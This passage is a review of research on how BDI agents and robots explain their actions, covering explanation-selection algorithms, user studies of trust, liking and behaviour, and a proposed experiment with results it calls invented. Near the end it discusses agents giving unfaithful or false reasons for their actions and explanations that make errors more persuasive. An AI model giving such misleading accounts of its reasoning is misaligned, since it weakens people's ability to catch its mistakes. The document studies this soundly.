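An explanation that cited the overall goal was about as useless as one that named the action, whereas the parents and children at the diabetes camp preferred goals. People in both studies may have wanted whatever they couldn't work out for themselves, which would explain the difference. In the dishwasher example, the user has just given the robot its goal, so hearing it again adds nothing. Jimmy's robot chose its own goals, and its listeners couldn't be sure what they were. The same preference would explain why firefighting novices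 wanted beliefs, though none of these studies measured what the participants already knew.

### Two algorithms for a kitchen robot

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* turns these findings into two algorithms. The first predicts which actions will surprise the user. For every action, the robot keeps a set of actions that the user expects to come next. When it adopts a plan, it checks each pair of consecutive steps. If the second step isn't in the expected set for the first, the robot marks the second step for explanation and adds it to that set. A robot that starts with empty sets therefore explains each new pair only once. A designer can fill in common pairs beforehand, such as opening a door and going through it, or keep separate sets for different users.

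This takes little computation, but it ignores circumstances. Suppose Jo's agent explains one morning that it is going from its desk to the kitchen because Ann is out. The next day Ann is in, and the agent makes the same trip because the pod machine is broken. A colleague would be puzzled, but the agent would say nothing because the pair is already in its set. The published version also compares only steps within one plan, so it never checks the first step. In the dishwasher example, the surprising trip may be the first step of a plan for opening the door.

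The second algorithm builds the explanation. It collects the context conditions of the plans that led to the action, then looks ahead for the first step that will change one of those conditions. For the trip to the dishwasher, the result should be:

```
condition:  dishwasherDoor(closed)
steps:      navigateTo(dishwasher), openDoor(dishwasher)
```

In English, the explanation is that the robot is going to the dishwasher to open it because the door is closed. It gives the user the relevant fact and the immediate purpose, and leaves out the cups and the rest of the task.

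The description of this algorithm includes the current plan's condition, but the formula covers only the plans above the current one. If the closed door is a condition of the current plan, following the formula literally would leave it out. If a plan has nothing above it, the robot would list its remaining steps without giving any reasons. Adding the current plan's condition to the formula fixes both problems.

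A harder problem is that the algorithm collects every condition in the hierarchy and has no test for which ones are key. With several layers of plans, its output could resemble the long list of beliefs that participants rated lower. It also leaves out rejected options, so it can't provide the comparison that SAM's users valued. The prototype runs in Jason with a simulated household robot, and nobody has yet asked users to judge its explanations.

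### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Most of these studies are small. The three behind the guidelines of Harbers and colleagues had 58 participants in total, and the kitchen survey had 33. The survey of household robots was large enough to detect modest effects, but its participants, like SAM's, only read about what the machine did. People reading a scenario are told about the action and have nothing else to do, whereas someone cooking dinner may not notice it or have time to take in three reasons for it.

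More importantly, the participants judged how useful or convincing an explanation seemed, and nobody checked what they had learned. The navy instructors chose explanations to help trainees understand, but no trainees took part. A better test would be to ask people what the agent will do next, or what it would have done if there had been a bicycle. Approval may not predict behaviour either. In a later study of two and a half to three months, Kaptein found that children with diabetes followed a system's suggestions more often when it gave no explanation.

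Users' preferences also can't show whether an explanation is faithful, since SAM's users had no way to find out whether SAM had compared the bus with walking.

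## What explanations do to trust and understanding

A person who likes SAM's explanation may still be unable to guess what SAM will do tomorrow. Experiments on explanation measure at least four outcomes that are easy to confuse. With Jo's agent, a researcher could measure them like this:

| Outcome | Test |
|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ask people whether it was satisfying |
| Feeling that one understands | Ask people whether they understand why the agent went to the kitchen |
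| Being able to predict the agent | Ask people where it will go tomorrow, when Ann is in, and check their answers |
| Appropriate trust | See whether people let the agent carry on when it is right and stop it when it is wrong |

Trust is appropriate when it results from the agent's actual trustworthiness. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the usual test, which is to vary a system's trustworthiness and measure how much people rely on the system. Most experiments with BDI agents have used ratings instead.

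### Full, contrastive or no explanation

The most detailed of these experiments is Winikoff's from 2026. He recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and received 161 responses. He removed 30 people who failed at least one attention check and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent. Of the remaining 104, about a third had received full explanations, a third contrastive ones and a third none.

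Everyone read about three actions by a pancake robot and three by a rescue drone. After each action, they rated the explanation, if they were given one, and said whether the system had done what it should. After each system's third action, they filled in a longer questionnaire about trust. At the end, all three groups saw both kinds of explanation for every action and chose between them.

In one scenario, the robot has no mixer, so it mixes the batter by hand. The full explanation consists of the robot's goal of preparing the batter, its wider goal of cooking pancakes, and the lack of a mixer. The contrastive explanation is "I did this because I do not have a mixer."

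People preferred the contrastive explanation in this case, but not in every scenario:

| Action | Reasons in the full explanation | Preferred explanation | Confidence that the action was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than full |
| Mix by hand | 3 | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than full |
| Flip the pancake with a spatula | 4 | Full | Lower with full than with none |
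| Fly towards a charging station | 4 | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| Hand over supplies | 7 | No clear preference | No clear difference |
| Fly to the depot | 7 | Opinion split | No clear difference |

For the spatula and the charging station, people preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one, yet those who received full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who received none.

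The median trust scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| System | Contrastive | None | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The paper is inconsistent about which median for full explanations belongs to the robot and which to the drone, but full explanations come last either way. Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone). Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that explaining an action builds more trust than saying nothing.

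The evidence about understanding is weaker. People rated how well they understood each decision, and the contrastive group gave significantly higher ratings in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041). If explanations made no difference, six independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 26% of the time. The experiment also didn't test whether people could predict what the robot or drone would do next.

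### Were the full explanations too long?

Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce trust, but his own results fit this poorly. The two longest explanations had seven reasons each and produced no clear drop in confidence, while the two that clearly lowered confidence had only four. The full and contrastive groups also didn't differ significantly in whether they said an explanation had too much detail. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review, describes research in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

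The content of the drone's explanations may have mattered more. In one scenario, the drone flies off to charge just after accepting a request to guide a responder, but its full explanation includes "I have not received any new requests". In the other two drone scenarios, its job is to deliver supplies, but the full explanations mention a task to guide the responder. The contrastive explanations leave these details out. A reader who noticed these apparent mistakes could reasonably trust the drone less. This doesn't account for the pancake robot, whose full explanations match its situation.

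The comparison with no explanation has another problem. People who received an explanation rated it on nine questions before they answered the ones about trust. Over six scenarios, they gave 54 ratings that the group without explanations did not. Looking for faults in an explanation may make people more critical of the system, so the experiment could have hidden a real benefit of contrastive explanations.

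Winikoff also suggests that some contrastive explanations used a foil nobody had in mind. This fits the charging station example as well as the spatula one. People probably wondered why the drone didn't guide the responder, not why it didn't start charging. The reason was the low battery, which the contrastive explanation omits. A poor foil can therefore explain why people preferred the full explanation, but not why full explanations lowered confidence compared with no explanation, since full explanations don't use a foil.

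### Teams that felt better informed

Feeling better informed also doesn't guarantee better teamwork. In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) had 16 people each work with a BDI agent to find coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. The players couldn't see each other, so they had to coordinate by message. In one session, the agent reported what it saw and did ("I'm going to Room B3"), and in the other it also gave its goal ("I am going to Room B3 to search for an orange block").

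People felt they had a better idea of what the agent was doing when it gave its goals (6.1 against 5.1 out of 7). Fifteen of the 16 thought the agent gave the right amount of information when it included its goals, and ten thought it gave too little when it didn't. But the teams took about as long with explanations (596 seconds on average) as without them (593). Times varied by about 100 seconds from person to person, so an experiment this small could easily have missed a half-minute improvement.

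Harbers and colleagues also found that people's ratings of their team correlated negatively with its actual performance (−0.55 in the sessions with explanations). They interpret this as a sign that people judged their teams poorly, but they measured performance in seconds, where a lower number is better. They don't state whether they used the raw times in the correlation. If they did, the negative correlation would mean that people judged their teams fairly well.

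Kap (2022), in *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, found a similar gap between ratings and results in a search-and-rescue study at Delft University of Technology. Kap asked 46 people to lead a robot through a simulated disaster site. The robot gave advice, for example on whether to clear a blocked entrance. For half the participants, it explained its advice in the style that people in an earlier survey had ranked highest for a team leader in that situation. For the other half, it picked a style at random. Both versions contained the same amount of information.

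| Measure | Adapted style | Random style | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 5.32 | 4.84 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with explanations | 5.87 | 5.07 | Yes |
| Felt understanding | 5.99 | 5.33 | Yes |
| Survivors saved | 36% | 34% | No |
| Awareness of the situation, out of 100 | 84 | 82 | No |
| Times the leader followed the robot's advice | 4.70 | 6.17 | Yes |

The group that reported more trust followed the robot's advice less often. Kap suggests that these leaders understood the robot better and so made up their own minds. The study didn't record how much advice the robot gave, so they may also have received less of it. Either way, a trust questionnaire can't replace measuring what people do.

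### Children who ignored the suggestion

*Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2019) did measure people's behaviour, in a study that lasted up to three months. In it, 48 children with type 1 diabetes used an app with a virtual robot at home. The app showed them four activities, and the robot always suggested the one at the top. Sometimes it gave no reason, and at other times it explained what it wanted the child to learn, either plainly or in emotional terms ("It would make me happy if you…").

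The children chose the suggested activity 23% of the time when the robot gave no reason, 7% with a plain explanation and 11% with an emotional one. This comparison used data from only 15 children, according to Kaptein's thesis. The difference between no explanation and any explanation was significant (p = 0.011), but neither style alone differed significantly from no explanation after he corrected for multiple tests. Explanations had no detectable effect on how long the children played the quiz or how often they asked for another tip.

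Kaptein offers three possible reasons why children chose the suggested activity less often when it came with an explanation. They may not have read the longer text and so chosen at random, they may have thought they already knew what the activity would teach, or the explanation may have made them stubborn. The first reason doesn't fit the numbers well, because children picking at random from four activities would choose the suggested one about 25% of the time. That is close to the rate without an explanation and well above the rates with one. Random choice could explain the difference only if the longer text also made more children close the screen.

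The explanation helped the children if they skipped lessons they already knew, even though it made them follow the robot's suggestions less often, but it harmed them if they only thought they knew the lesson. To find out which happened, the researchers would have needed to test what each child knew about the suggested topic.

### Predicting an agent and catching its mistakes

Some recent studies of other kinds of agents test understanding directly. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people watched part of an agent's run, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. They were significantly more likely to predict correctly with the paper's explanations than with none, and these explanations worked about as well as ones by human experts. Correct predictions are better evidence of understanding than a rating, because a person can't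 predict well just by feeling confident.

The result depends on what people have to predict. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people which of four goals a game-playing agent was pursuing. With two explanation methods that focus on the agent's next action, they were right 28.7% and 22.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A BDI agent could state its goal, but then the test would measure only whether people had read the explanation. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes this limitation and suggests also asking about subgoals. Another option is to explain one decision and ask about a different situation.

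Finding errors seems to be harder. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a language model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when its reasoning was flawed. People who reported more trust also found fewer flaws.

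Explanations can make a model's errors more persuasive. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared people who labelled items with and without a model's help. When the model was wrong, seeing its evidence, reasoning and judgements cut their odds of a correct label by about 54%. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on a model, mostly when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy stayed about the same.

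Some results are positive. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports one task in which people given explanations agreed most often with correct predictions and recovered most often from wrong ones. In another task, people given explanations recovered least often, though the difference wasn't significant. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's plan. People overlooked errors least often with prompts about the plan's assumptions and most often with "what if" prompts. This is encouraging for BDI agents, because a plan's context condition already lists its assumptions.

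### More trust is not always better

Winikoff calls the systems in his experiment trustworthy, and every action they took was sensible, so any increase in trust counted as an improvement, even one that a cheerful message with no information could have produced. People's trust in the systems also correlated with their general trust in technology (0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone), so part of it had nothing to do with these systems.

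*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that a mostly reliable system can still mislead people. The AI gave correct advice 75% of the time. People followed correct advice 67.8% of the time with the plainest interface and 77.4% with the richest. But they overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time with the plainest interface and only 35.4% with the richest. With the richest interface, people were more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when they should.

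Combining these rates gives the share of decisions that people got right. The second row shows what would happen if they behaved the same way with a much worse AI:

| How often the AI is right | Plainest interface | Richest interface |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 62% | 67% |
| 25% | 50% | 46% |

An experiment that includes only good advice would show the 9.6-point gain but not the harm that the same change in behaviour does when the AI is bad.

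### A design that could test appropriate trust

Harbers and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with a less capable agent, such as a colour-blind one, to see whether explanations help people adapt to its weaknesses. Other studies have already used faulty agents. The driving assistant in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) recommends the wrong direction about 30% of the time. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people look for the event that makes a simulated car switch from normal driving to a different policy.

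A similar test for BDI agents could use the search for coffee. Participants would watch a map of the building and decide before each trip whether to let the agent go or send it elsewhere. They would earn money for good decisions. On about 30% of trips, the agent would have a false belief, such as that Ann is out when the participant can see her at her desk.

Separate groups would receive no explanation, a full one, a contrastive one, or a message that only restates the action. The restated action would show whether people respond to the reasons or just to having something to read. All the groups would answer the same questions. The explanations would come from the trace, so an agent with a false belief would report that belief.

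The researchers would then compare how often people accept sound and faulty decisions. These results are invented:

| Explanation | Accept sound decisions | Accept faulty decisions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Persuasive but unhelpful | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| Helpful | 85% | 30% | 55 points |

Only the helpful explanation improves people's judgement of when to rely on the agent. If the experiment had left out the faulty decisions, the persuasive explanation would have looked just as good.

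This test might reverse Winikoff's result. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that Ann is out and fetches its own card to use in the kitchen. If a participant asks why it didn't borrow a colleague's card, the contrastive explanation is that it had its own card and preferred to use it. The full explanation also includes the false belief about Ann, which the participant could correct. Participants given contrastive explanations might therefore trust the agent more and catch fewer of its mistakes. Asking "why not Ann's office?" would reveal the error, but a participant who doesn't suspect a problem may never ask.

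After the trips, participants should predict what the agent would do in new situations, without any explanation. For example, they might say where it would go if Ann were in but the pod machine were broken. Some people may learn to predict the agent without learning when to overrule it, so the experiment needs to measure both.

A further version could give participants false explanations. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which some people saw a self-driving car that correctly described its actions but gave the wrong reason for them. For Jo's agent, the false explanation could be "I preferred the kitchen" when the agent chose the kitchen plan only because it came first in the file. Participants who believed this would expect the agent to keep choosing the kitchen after a programmer had reordered the plans, and their wrong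 predictions would show how much the false explanation had misled them.
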